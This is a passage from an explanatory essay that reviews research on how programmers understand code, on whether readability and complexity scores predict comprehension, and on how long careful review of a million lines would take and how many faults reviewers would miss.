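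An odd program can also slow experienced readers down. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, used a program that printed ten square roots, with a blank where the variable N should get its value. An "if" test elsewhere handled negative values of N. The test would be pointless unless N could be negative, so an experienced programmer would infer that the program read N from its input. A second version added a line that set N to zero before the loop. This hinted that the missing value came from the program rather than from input, because a variable initialised by the program usually gets its later values from the program too.

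The extra line made novices significantly less likely to have the program read N from input. More advanced programmers chose to read N from input about as often in both versions, which suggests that they knew which clue to follow. But the extra line slowed them down. They were faster than the novices without it and significantly slower than the novices with it. Soloway and Ehrlich argue that only the advanced programmers had noticed that the clues conflicted.

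They later called conventions like these "rules of discourse". For example, a variable's name should reflect its function, and a program shouldn't contain code that never runs. O'Brien, summarising their later experiments in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, reports that experts' performance fell to near the level of novices when programs broke these conventions.

### Where readers look

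If beacons matter, experienced readers should treat some lines as more important than others. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) tested this with three experiments in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, with 45, 30 and 19 people. The code performed a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. Experienced readers singled out the lines that showed what the code did, and novices hardly did.

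Wiedenbeck began testing beacons in the 1980s, and according to Maletic's slides, experienced programmers recall beacon lines much faster than novices. That fits the theory that readers use beacons to recognise what code does, but experts may have rebuilt those lines from the program's purpose, as in Shneiderman and Mayer's recall experiment.

Eye-tracking cameras avoid this problem. Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026), in *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, analysed recordings of students reading 16 Java programs of 12 to 37 lines. For each program, the students had two and a half minutes to answer a question such as what value a variable has when line 6 runs for the second time. The researchers kept 200 attempts, 119 of them successful.

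Horikawa and colleagues examined Java's "for" loops, whose first line has three parts: a starting value, a condition for continuing, and an update that usually adds one to a counter. Readers glanced from the update to the condition in an average of 43 percent of successful attempts and 31 percent of unsuccessful ones. Looking back and forth between only the starting value and the condition was more common in the unsuccessful attempts. The researchers suggest that successful readers understood the loops better because they kept relating the update to the other parts.

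The programs may explain some of this, because people's eyes may move differently over different code. Eight programs were easy and eight were hard. The easy ones accounted for 84 of the 119 successes, and the hard ones for 69 of the 81 failures. The same problem affects a finding about programs with three methods, where successful readers looked more often from the main method to one of the helpers. Horikawa and colleagues interpret this as following the calls between methods, but 8 of the 11 successes came from two programs in which the main method calls that helper, compared with 17 of the 40 failures.

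The students also had a written specification of each program, so they didn't need to recognise what it was for. Recognition wouldn't have answered the questions anyway, because someone who recognises that a program finds a maximum still has to follow the loop to say what a variable holds on its second pass. The study is therefore about the careful reading that recognition lets people skip, and it gives tentative evidence that attending to the details of a loop's first line helps when the question depends on them.

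### What names contribute

Names are the beacons that programmers can most easily change, since renaming a variable everywhere doesn't affect what a program does. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt tested professional developers on code whose names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words. Their short paper on the same question, *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, reports that people found defects faster when the names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or letters.

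In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger, Holt and colleagues compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones. They asked 88 Java developers to find a semantic defect, meaning a place where valid code does the wrong thing. With descriptive names, developers found it about 14 percent faster. They also spent more time on the lines before the defect and changed reading direction less often, as if they had less need to go back and check what something meant.

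The advantage of descriptive names disappeared when the developers looked for a syntax error, a mistake in the form of the code that a reader can spot without knowing its purpose. Only the more experienced developers showed the advantage at all. Both results make sense if descriptive names work by reminding readers of something they already know. A name like `exchangeRate` is little help to someone who has never dealt with currencies, or to someone looking for a missing bracket.

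Scanniello and colleagues (2017), however, found no clear difference between abbreviated and full-word names when people fixed faults. Perhaps programmers read `cnt` as "count" so easily that the missing letters don't matter, though that wouldn't explain why Hofmeister and colleagues found a disadvantage. In an online survey, Beniamini and colleagues found that people strongly associate even some single letters with particular types and meanings (abstract in It Will Never Work in Theory, *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, 2021). Most programmers, for example, expect the `i` and `j` in the sorting routine to be loop counters.

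A name can also suggest the wrong idea. Avidan and Feitelson found examples of misleading names that interfered with people's understanding of code. Brooks's theory suggests why such names might do more harm than meaningless ones. A reader who sees a function called `sort_amounts` forms a hypothesis before reading any of its code and then looks for evidence that it is right, whereas the name `f` gives her no hypothesis, so she has to look at the statements.

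### Code that machines have written

All of these experiments used short programs, and none tested readers on code from a synthesized system, so what follows is extrapolation. It rests on the idea that recognition saves time because new code resembles code the reader already knows.

A system that searches for programs by testing candidates against examples has no built-in preference for the forms people use. The averaging program that 41 of 44 readers failed on is correct and shorter than the conventional version, so a search that favored short programs might well choose it. Readers would then have to work bottom-up, or would assume the usual plan and be wrong. Functions that a machine has invented through library learning could cause similar trouble until people learned what they did. A strange function may become as familiar as a swap if it appears in a thousand places, but probably not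 if it appears only once.

Language models learn from code that people wrote, so we might expect them to produce familiar plans and sensible names. That should make their code quick to recognise, which helps anyone who has to read a lot of it. But if a model writes a bubble sort with a 2 where the 1 should be, an experienced reader may recognise the familiar shape and skip the line with the mistake. The studies of unconventional programs are only indirect evidence for this, because those programs were correct.

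A top-down reader can still check such details if she asks about them. If she asks whether the sorting routine reaches the last item, she has a hypothesis specific enough to compare with the code. She would go straight to the limits of the inner loop and probably find the mistake within a minute. But she has to think of the question first, and even this nine-line function raises several.

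## Do readability scores show whether people understand code?

Readers can check only the details they think to ask about, and nobody has time to question every function in a large system. Many teams therefore use software that gives code a score estimating how readable or complex it is. The software can score a million lines far faster than anyone can read them, so it would be very useful if a good score meant that people understood the code.

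### Scores built from opinions

Readability scores are usually based on people's opinions. As Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Buse and Weimer had about 120 people judge the readability of 100 short pieces of code. Buse and Weimer measured features of each piece, such as line lengths, blank lines, comments, loops and operators, and trained a model to predict the judgments from those features, so the model can score code that nobody has judged.

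Posnett and colleagues predicted the same judgments more accurately with fewer features. Dorn also improved the predictions by adding visual features, such as how well the characters line up from one line to the next. But all these models predict how readable people find code, so even a perfect model could only replace asking people for their ratings.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of code that is readable but not necessarily understood. Four lines of Java fetch a website's cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores on a user's device) and attach them to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, so developers would find them readable and they would score well on existing readability models. But someone who hasn't used `getCookie` before can't tell from these lines whether it can fail, return nothing, or change something elsewhere.

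### Counting loops and tests

Software calculates complexity scores by counting certain structures in the code, so the scores don't depend on opinions. Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976, estimates the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, we can work it out by counting the two-way decisions, such as loops and "if" tests, and adding one.

SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as a measure of how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) describe its rules in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. Each loop, "if" test or other break in the straight-line flow adds one point, plus another for each such structure it is nested inside.

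We can compute both scores for the faulty sorting routine, which never reaches the last item:

```
def sort_amounts(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n - 1):
        for j in range(n - 2 - i):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                temp = a[j]
                a[j] = a[j + 1]
                a[j + 1] = temp
    return a
```

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
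| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| Outer loop | 1 | 1 |
| Inner loop | 1 | 2 |
| "If" test | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

If the two loops and the test came one after another instead of being nested, the cyclomatic score would still be 4, but the cognitive score would fall to 3. That seems sensible, because someone reading the nested version has to keep track of both loops while working out the test.

Neither the cyclomatic nor the cognitive score would change if somebody fixed the mistake by replacing the 2 with a 1, or renamed the function `f`. The shop's payment function has a single loop, so its cyclomatic score is 2 and its cognitive score is 1. Both are close to the lowest possible, and deleting the pause would not change them.

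As early evidence for its score, SonarSource reported a 77 percent acceptance rate across 22 open-source projects. It counted developers as accepting the score if they fixed the code that the score flagged. But developers may fix flagged code because they find it confusing or because they want the warning to go away, so a fix doesn't show that the new version is easier to understand.

### 121 measures and 63 people

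Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures on real code. They chose 50 methods, most between 30 and 70 lines long, from ten Java systems, and made the selection as varied as they could. 63 developers and students each tried to understand up to eight methods, making 444 attempts in total. Participants could search the web and look up other code that the method used, as they would at work.

When people finished with a method, they clicked a button to say whether they understood it. If they said they did, the software hid the method and asked three questions. One was about a name, such as what "CMS" stood for, and the others were about the purpose of other code that the method used. The researchers combined the answers, the time taken and people's own judgments into six measures of understanding.

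The 121 candidates included cyclomatic complexity, the features behind the readability models, and others concerning the documentation or the reader's years of experience. The researchers also estimated how familiar each outside component would be based on how often about 57,000 other projects used it. This estimate might have helped with cases like `getCookie`.

None of the 121 measures captured how well people understood the code. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues' summary of the results, only one measure had even a weak correlation with time (0.11). Eight had weak correlations with people's judgments of whether they understood the method, the strongest being −0.13.

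Some methods may still have been harder than others. A method's complexity score is the same for every reader, but the researchers were trying to predict how well each person would understand it. They point out that an Android developer may easily understand a method from a phone app that a Java developer without Android experience finds difficult. Even a score that ranked the methods perfectly by average difficulty could therefore have a low correlation with individual results. The questions were also a rough test, since someone can know what a method does and forget what an abbreviation stood for.

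Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 324 attempts by 46 people. They combined the measures in one statistical model instead of testing each separately. The model had some ability to distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts, and features of the code had a small but statistically significant correlation with understanding. They concluded that more data might make a useful score possible. Scalabrino and colleagues then tested combinations of measures on their larger set of 444 attempts. The combinations did better than single measures, but the researchers still considered them too inaccurate for practical use.

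### Longer times, similar answers

Cognitive complexity was not among those 121 measures. Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested it separately, using data from ten earlier experiments. They calculated a separate average correlation for each kind of result:

| Result | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
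| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If the score works, people should take longer over code with a high score, answer fewer questions about it correctly and rate it as harder. They did take longer, and they rated it as somewhat harder. But the score correlated only weakly with correct answers, and in at least one experiment people did better on code with higher scores.

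Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for the difficulty by spending more time. If so, the score predicts readers' effort better than their success. It could become a better predictor of success when readers are short of time.

The correlation of 0.54 isn't directly comparable with the much weaker results in the study of 121 measures, because Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each piece of code before calculating it. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, so the figure concerns which code takes longer on average and would be a poor guide to how long a particular person will take. Some of the correlation may come from length, since longer functions tend to have more loops and tests.

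Most of the code in the ten experiments was simple, too. SonarSource's tool warns by default about functions with a cognitive complexity above 15, but only two of the experiments included any code above that level. Muñoz Barón and colleagues say they can't recommend a threshold. A team that gets every function down to 15 has no experimental evidence that 15 is low enough.

In an older study, Kasto and Whalley compared several complexity measures with the exam answers of 93 students on a Java course. Cyclomatic complexity correlated significantly with how well students worked out a program's output, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. The exam programs were very short, but the result makes sense because extra branches give people more to trace, while the purpose may still be easy to recognise.

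### Predicting people's answers

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict how people respond to code. Other researchers had trained the model, Centaur, on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The test used data from nine published studies of program comprehension. For each question, Centaur received the instructions, the code and the participant's earlier answers, and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The aim was to predict the participant's answer even when it was wrong, so if someone wrote 10 when the program printed 11, the best prediction was 10.

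Lehmen and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual answer. A correct prediction made with complete certainty scores zero, and the score rises as the probability falls. Centaur averaged 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama 3.1, the language model its developers built it from. Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies, although the overall improvement was small.

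Predicting what people did is closer to human understanding than counting loops. But 12,100 of the roughly 25,600 responses were readability ratings collected by Buse and Weimer, which are opinions. Removing the code made relatively little difference to how well either model predicted those ratings. The models could still use a person's earlier ratings, and someone who has given mostly high ratings will probably give another high one. In most of the studies where people worked out a program's output, by contrast, predictions became much worse without the code.

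Lehmen and colleagues did not compare Centaur with complexity scores or try to predict how long people would take. A more accurate model of this kind could help a team find functions that many readers would get wrong. Its forecasts would still be based on other people's answers to other code, and a good forecast for a function wouldn't mean that anyone had read it.

### Code that a machine finds readable

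If machines can predict what people find readable, they might also be able to rewrite code to make it more readable. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to refactor 230 Java files for readability, which meant restructuring the code without changing what it does. They then had the model refactor its own output, for five rounds in total. The share of lines left unchanged rose from 45 percent in the first round to 92 percent in the fifth.

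The researchers also made versions of each file with meaningless names or no comments. After five rounds of refactoring, these had a structure similar to that of the refactored originals. Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal notion of readable code and moves towards it. But when they prompted it to focus on naming, it changed names in every round, sometimes back to earlier ones.

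The results show that the changes became smaller, but no experiment with human readers followed to test whether people would understand the final code better. Peitek and colleagues call their impressions of improvement anecdotal. Some changes might even make the code harder to understand. The average file went from about three methods to about six, and da Costa and colleagues found that moving a step into its own method can slow beginners down when the program is very simple. Complexity scores would not have predicted that. A program that computes the area of a square has no loops or conditionals, so its cognitive complexity is 0 with or without the extra method.

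GPT-5.1 also removed most of the comments placed among the instructions, cutting the average from 1.3 per file to 0.2. Such a comment might explain that the pause in the payment function keeps the shop under the bank's limit. Without it, the function would look tidier, but the next reader would be less likely to learn why the pause is there.

Refactoring also introduced a few faults. The researchers ran existing tests on 154 of the files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percent per round. They inspected the failures and found that the code typically failed only in an unusual case, such as an empty input.

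### When clear code feels understood

People who can follow every line of a function may feel that they understand it. This could be an example of what Rozenblit and Keil call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. Someone reading the payment function can say what each line does and feel confident that she understands it, but if a colleague asks why it waits 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, she may realise that she doesn't know.

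Scalabrino and colleagues had noticed in earlier work that developers could believe they understood code when they didn't. They therefore included a measure called deceptiveness, which records when someone says they understand a method but does badly on questions about it. This is evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that clear layout or good names caused it, or that people would have noticed the gap in their understanding if they had tried to explain the method.

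Researchers could test for the illusion more directly by asking programmers to rate their understanding of some code, explain it step by step and then rate their understanding again. Half could see a tidy version and half an untidy one. If confidence fell further in the tidy group, that would suggest readability had misled them. None of the experiments above did this. It is reasonable to expect the illusion with code, but these experiments don't show how common it is or whether readable code makes it worse.

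### What a good score is worth

People will probably spend less time, on average, on a function with a low cognitive complexity score than on one with a higher score. The score can therefore help teams decide which functions to simplify first, or where reviewers will need more time. People will probably find code with a good readability score readable, which has some value for those who work with it every day.

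Both kinds of score usually apply to short pieces of code, and a change can improve them without making the whole program easier to understand. Suppose somebody moves the inner loop of the sorting routine, with its "if" test, into a separate function. The original function now has a cognitive complexity of 1 and the new one has 3, so the total falls from 6 to 4. The reader still has to understand the same two loops and test, and now also how the two functions fit together.

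A machine optimized for low scores could make thousands of such changes in a large system. Low scores went with short reading times in experiments where nobody had designed the code to get a low score, so the relationship might be weaker in the machine-edited system.

Even a much better score would not be evidence that people understand a system. Understanding also depends on the reader, and software that looks only at the code has no information about the reader. A synthesized system that nobody had ever opened would get the same score as an identical one whose maintainers knew it well, and the second system's score would stay the same if all its maintainers left. To find out whether maintainers understand a system, someone has to ask them questions they could get wrong, such as what would happen to the shop's payments if somebody deleted the pause.

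## How long would people need to read a million lines carefully, and what would they miss?

Maintainers have to spend time reading a system's code before they can answer questions about what it would do. Developers already spend a large part of their working hours trying to understand code, and two groups of researchers have measured how much by logging developers' computer activity.

In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza analysed 197 hours of work by 18 developers on their own projects. The developers used Pharo, an integrated development environment (a program for writing, searching and running code). Recording software logged every keystroke, mouse movement and change of window. The researchers counted about 70 percent of the time as understanding and only about 5 percent as editing.

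They inferred most of the understanding time from pauses, assuming that a developer who neither typed nor moved the mouse for more than one second was thinking about the code. They discarded pauses of over five minutes as absences. Pauses account for about 66 of the 70 percentage points. Most of the rest is time when people moved the mouse without clicking, as many do to keep their place while reading.

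Minelli and colleagues point out that a developer who briefly checks his phone would be counted as understanding code, while one reading documentation outside the IDE wouldn't. They believe these errors balance out, but they hadn't yet tested this. Developers probably also spent some of the pauses planning new code. Three doctoral students supplied 86 percent of the hours, so the average mostly describes them.

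Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, extended this method to 78 professionals on seven projects at two outsourcing companies in China. They logged 3,148 hours, covering web browsers and document editors as well as the IDE. Comprehension took about 58 percent of the developers' time on average. The share was smaller for senior developers than for junior ones, and larger on projects in maintenance than on those still in development. These figures exclude navigation, the time spent finding the right place in the code. According to Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, navigation took 24 percent of the time in the study's results table, so including it would bring the total to 82 percent.

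Comprehension takes up a lot of a developer's day, although the exact share depends on how researchers interpret pauses and clicks. But neither study gives a reading speed. Developers look for the parts of a program relevant to their current task and often reread the same lines, so the hours don't show how much code they read or how carefully.

### Where the usual limits come from

The usual advice on reading speed comes from code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change for defects. Reviewers are often told to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

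Planned sessions of this kind go back to formal inspection, which Fagan described in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976. In the usual procedure, four to six reviewers each read the code alone, then meet to combine their findings, and the code's author repairs the defects (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*). The numbers in the advice come from a study of a later, less formal kind of review, which Cisco used on a conferencing product. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the study.

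For ten months, ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to the product before adding it to the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. They used Code Collaborator, a review tool from Smart Bear Software that automatically recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. Smart Bear analysed the data and published the results, concluding among other things that this lightweight style of review is effective and efficient. Smart Bear also sold the tool, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence for its advice on reviewing code, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

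Smart Bear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, so the company recommended 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. Density was also low when people read quickly, which led the company to suggest a limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that someone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

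The time limit mostly follows from the other two. If people shouldn't read more than 400 lines at once, or more than 400 an hour, they shouldn't read for more than an hour. AgileConnection says that concentration generally falls after 60 to 90 minutes, and that the match between this and the calculation makes the study more credible. But nobody at Cisco seems to have tested the time limit separately, for example by comparing people's first hour of reviewing with their second.

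The developers don't seem to have followed these limits. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes could account for much of that average, so a typical review may have been far shorter.

### Defects per line and the share of defects found

Low density doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer missed a lot, because the code may have had few defects to find. Consider two invented changes:

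| Change | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50% |
| Large | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 75% |

The large change might consist mostly of one name replaced in hundreds of places, which offers few opportunities for mistakes. Its reviewer found a larger share of the defects, but her review would score much lower on Smart Bear's measure of effectiveness. Researchers can calculate that share only if they know how many defects the code contained, and nobody knew that at Cisco.

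The link between defect density and review speed has a similar problem. Reviewers have to describe each defect they find and perhaps discuss it with the author, so code with many defects takes longer to review. Slow reviews would then have high defect densities even if reading slowly didn't help reviewers find more defects.

Smart Bear came across the same ambiguity in its own data. In about 15 percent of the reviews, authors had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. The authors may have found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. The company examined 300 of these reviews, saw many reviewers disputing the notes or considering effects elsewhere in the code, and concluded that the authors had fixed their mistakes. That may well be right, but then a low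 defect density was a sign of good code here, while Smart Bear had treated it as a sign of poor reviewing in long or fast reviews.

A later figure gives a similar reading speed. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* cites the book *Making Software* (2010) for the claim that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes in the first hour of the day, as long as she reads fewer than about 50 lines every ten minutes. That comes to six defects an hour at up to about 300 lines an hour, whereas Smart Bear advised expecting about 15 defects an hour. Neither defect rate shows what share of the defects reviewers find, so 200 to 400 lines an hour is a reasonable working assumption for careful reading, but researchers don't know that people miss little at that speed.

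### What reviewers count as a defect

Much of the difference between six and 15 defects an hour could come from what people count as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) explain in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* that some researchers count only problems that would make a program fail when it runs, while others count anything the reviewers agree should be better. They used the broad definition and classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75 percent didn't affect the software's visible behavior, but correcting them made the code easier to understand or change.

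Siy and Votta's earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, which Mäntylä and Lassenius summarise, had a similar result. Only 18 percent of the findings were defects that would cause a failure. Another 60 percent concerned how easy the code would be to work with later, and 22 percent were false alarms.

So a reviewer can log many defects but find few of the faults an auditor would care about. The other defects are still useful to find, particularly in a system that people will maintain for years.

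In a 2015 paper quoted on the blog Entropic Thoughts, Microsoft researchers reported that only about 15 percent of review comments at the company pointed to a possible defect. They took this as evidence that reviews often don't find the problems they are meant to find. As the blog post explains, that doesn't follow, because the 15 percent is a share of comments, and reviewers could find every defect in a change and still write most of their comments about something else.

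In the same paper, code authors considered only 33 percent of review comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the codebase. This rose to 67 percent by the reviewer's third review of the same part. This matters for a large system because someone who reads a million lines once is seeing nearly all of them for the first time.

Reviewers do notice many kinds of security problem. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, which many programs use for encrypted connections, and PHP, a programming language. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. The study doesn't show how often reviewers miss these problems, because a problem that nobody noticed leaves no comment to count.

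### Reviews of code with known faults

To measure what people miss, researchers need code whose faults they already know. Security researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection faults, which let an attacker enter database commands where the program expects ordinary text. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily better at finding them. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between people may come from how willing they were to report something they weren't sure about.

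Finding all seven vulnerabilities is a demanding test. If a developer has a 60 percent chance of finding each one, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding all seven is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3 percent. Among 30 such developers, there's a 43 percent chance that nobody would find them all. If each developer had a 90 percent chance per vulnerability, roughly half would have found all seven. The result is therefore consistent with developers finding most of the vulnerabilities, but not with the near-complete detection that a strong claim of safety would need.

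Warnings help people find faults they would otherwise miss. Another team asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review code that didn't check its input properly, then to review it again after a warning. The warning helped, but many still couldn't find the problem unless the code suggested a familiar kind of attack. Those who found it only after the warning could evidently read the code well enough, but had missed the problem because they weren't looking for it. To give reviewers the same help with a million lines, somebody would have to think of the right warning for each place that needed one.

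Deliberately hidden faults may be harder to find. For *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) built a demonstration voting machine with about 2,000 lines of code, which they also used for a university course assignment. They found that bugs were easy to introduce into such a system and difficult to detect in an audit. A reviewer could read 2,000 lines in five to ten hours at the usual pace, so the program's size doesn't explain the difficulty.

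Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner ran a similar exercise with Pvote, Yee's voting program. They had designed it to be as secure and easy to verify as they could make it, and then added a bug. In Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner describes how much help the reviewers had:

- They knew that a particular stretch of 100 lines contained at least one bug.
- They had a detailed written argument for why the original program was secure.
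- They could question Yee and Wagner, who promised true answers to anything the reviewers could have checked mechanically or looked up.

The two authors warned the reviewers not to trust them on anything else, because they wanted to simulate an insider attack. They had also chosen a bug that would go undetected in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some ballots and check the totals.

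Wagner offered the altered program as a puzzle, so he withheld the answer and asked people not to post it. His account is therefore more useful for showing what a fair test involves than for judging how well people did. A million lines contain 10,000 stretches of 100 lines, and an auditor of an ordinary system doesn't know which of them contain a bug and may have no author to question.

### Reading a million lines

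We can now estimate how long one careful pass would take. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

1. A reader covers 200 to 400 lines an hour.
2. She reads for two 90-minute sessions a day, 220 days a year, which gives her 660 hours of reading.
3. She reads each line once, in code that nobody changes in the meantime.

The first assumption comes from the Cisco study, with the weaknesses described above. The second is a guess at how much of this work a person could do for months without becoming careless. The table adds a slower pace for comparison:

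| Lines an hour | Hours for a million lines | Years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2,500 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 15.2 |

At the recommended pace, one pass would take about four to eight person-years. The lower figure is optimistic because it is based on 90-minute sessions at 400 lines an hour. Each session would cover 600 lines, more than Smart Bear's maximum for one sitting. With two one-hour sessions a day instead, the same reader would need 5.7 years.

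At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a reader has 9 to 18 seconds per line. She would have about 80 to 160 seconds for the nine-line sorting routine that never reaches the last item in its list. That is probably long enough to catch the mistake if she suspects the loop's limits and tries a short list, but it may not be if she starts at the top and works out every value. She would have at most 90 seconds for the payment function's five lines, in which she could follow every step but would hardly have time to find out whether the bank has a message limit.

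Some lines need much less time than this. A reader could get through a long list of country names quickly and spend the time she saves on a difficult loop. But the average leaves no time for asking colleagues, or for inspecting the running program and reading documents, both of which Xia and colleagues counted as comprehension. A single reader would also need at least four years to finish, and by then other people would probably have changed some of the code she read in the first year.

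### Adding a second reader

Sixty percent is a convenient figure for the share of faults that a careful reader would find. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Boehm and Basili for the estimate that reviews catch 60 percent of a product's defects. That's probably too high for one person, since a review may involve several people. The estimate also treats all defects alike, including those with no visible effect.

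Suppose, though, that each reader does find 60 percent of the faults and misses 40 percent. If the readers' misses are independent, two readers would both miss 40 percent of 40 percent, or 16 percent, and three would all miss 6.4 percent.

Suppose the million lines contain 5,000 faults that affect what the system does, or five per 1,000 lines. Given these shares, one reader would miss 2,000 of them and two readers together would miss 800. The rate of five is a rough assumption, based on the low end of the 20 to 30 defects per 1,000 lines that Smart Bear expected reviewers to find in mature code. A quarter of those would affect what the system does, if the proportions that Mäntylä and Lassenius found apply here.

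But the misses wouldn't be independent, because some faults are harder to find than others for nearly everyone. Imagine that half the faults are easy and half are hard:

| Faults | One reader misses | Two readers both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10% | 1% |
| Hard half | 70% | 49% |
| All | 40% | 25% |

Each reader still finds 60 percent of the faults overall, but two readers together miss 25 percent instead of 16, or 1,250 faults instead of 800. A third reader would reduce this to 17 percent rather than 6.4, and nearly all the remaining faults would be in the hard half. If every reader found the same 60 percent, adding readers would not reduce the number of faults missed.

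Different readers tend to miss the same defects, for reasons seen in the earlier experiments. Programmers learn the same standard patterns, so they are all likely to skip the same line in a loop that looks like an ordinary bubble sort. Nearly everyone who tried to fill in the missing line of the unconventional averaging program got it wrong, so a second opinion would rarely have helped. No reader of the payment function knows the bank's rules unless somebody provides them. Many companies expect developers to catch security problems in review without training them to do so, and colleagues without that training will probably miss many of the same problems.

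An organisation can reduce the overlap by giving readers different jobs. One person might look only for places where the program uses input without checking it, while another checks what happens when a payment fails. Some forms of inspection work this way, but Porter and colleagues suggest that teams rarely use them because they are reluctant to give up the safety of having everyone look for everything.

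### What happened with larger teams

Porter and colleagues tested whether extra reviewers help during real work at Lucent Technologies. Eleven experienced developers, with occasional help from others, carried out 88 inspections of a new compiler's code over 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each inspection one, two or four reviewers besides the author. Some code went to two separate teams, and in half of the two-team set-ups the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

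If each reviewer independently found 60 percent of the defects, two would find 84 percent and four would find 97 percent, about 1.6 times as many as one person. In the experiment, neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects people found, but some combinations of the two made inspections take much longer from start to finish.

Extra reviewers might still help. Some code has more defects than other code, and with only 88 inspections, that variation could hide a moderate benefit. The researchers also had to use defects found per 1,000 lines, as Smart Bear later did, because they didn't know how many defects the code contained.

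Porter and colleagues had hoped to estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers, a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one reviewer finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first found two-thirds of the second's defects. If she found the same share of all defects, there are about 30 in total. But the reviewers at Lucent often had no defects in common, so the researchers decided the method wasn't suitable for their data.

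This lack of overlap is evidence that individual reviewers in those inspections found less than the 60 percent of defects that the calculation assumes. Two people who each find 60 percent of the defects in a piece of code must have at least 20 percent of the defects in common, because their shares add up to 120 percent. If their lists don't overlap at all, they found at most half of the defects each, on average.

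The result for team size is puzzling, because we might expect people who find different defects to do much better as a team. Reviewers may read less carefully when they know colleagues are reading the same code, or larger teams may have helped by an amount too small to detect. The experiment can't rule out either explanation. In either case, an organisation that pays for a second pass shouldn't assume it will catch 60 percent of what the first one missed.

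### The price of one pass

Four to eight person-years isn't much for a large organisation. Twenty readers could finish in 42 to 83 working days. Assuming a reader costs 200,000 dollars a year to employ, one pass would cost about 760,000 to 1.5 million dollars. Having a second person read every line would double that. Many small companies and volunteer projects couldn't afford it, but a bank or a government could if the system mattered enough.

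Some organisations have already reviewed code on this scale. Porter and colleagues report that a typical release of Lucent's telephone switching software added or changed about half a million lines on a base of five million, and could need roughly 1,500 inspections with at least four people in each. At Cisco, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines in ten months. At a careful pace of 400 lines an hour, with one reviewer per change, that would take each developer about 16 hours a month. They may have read faster, but the careful pace would have been possible.

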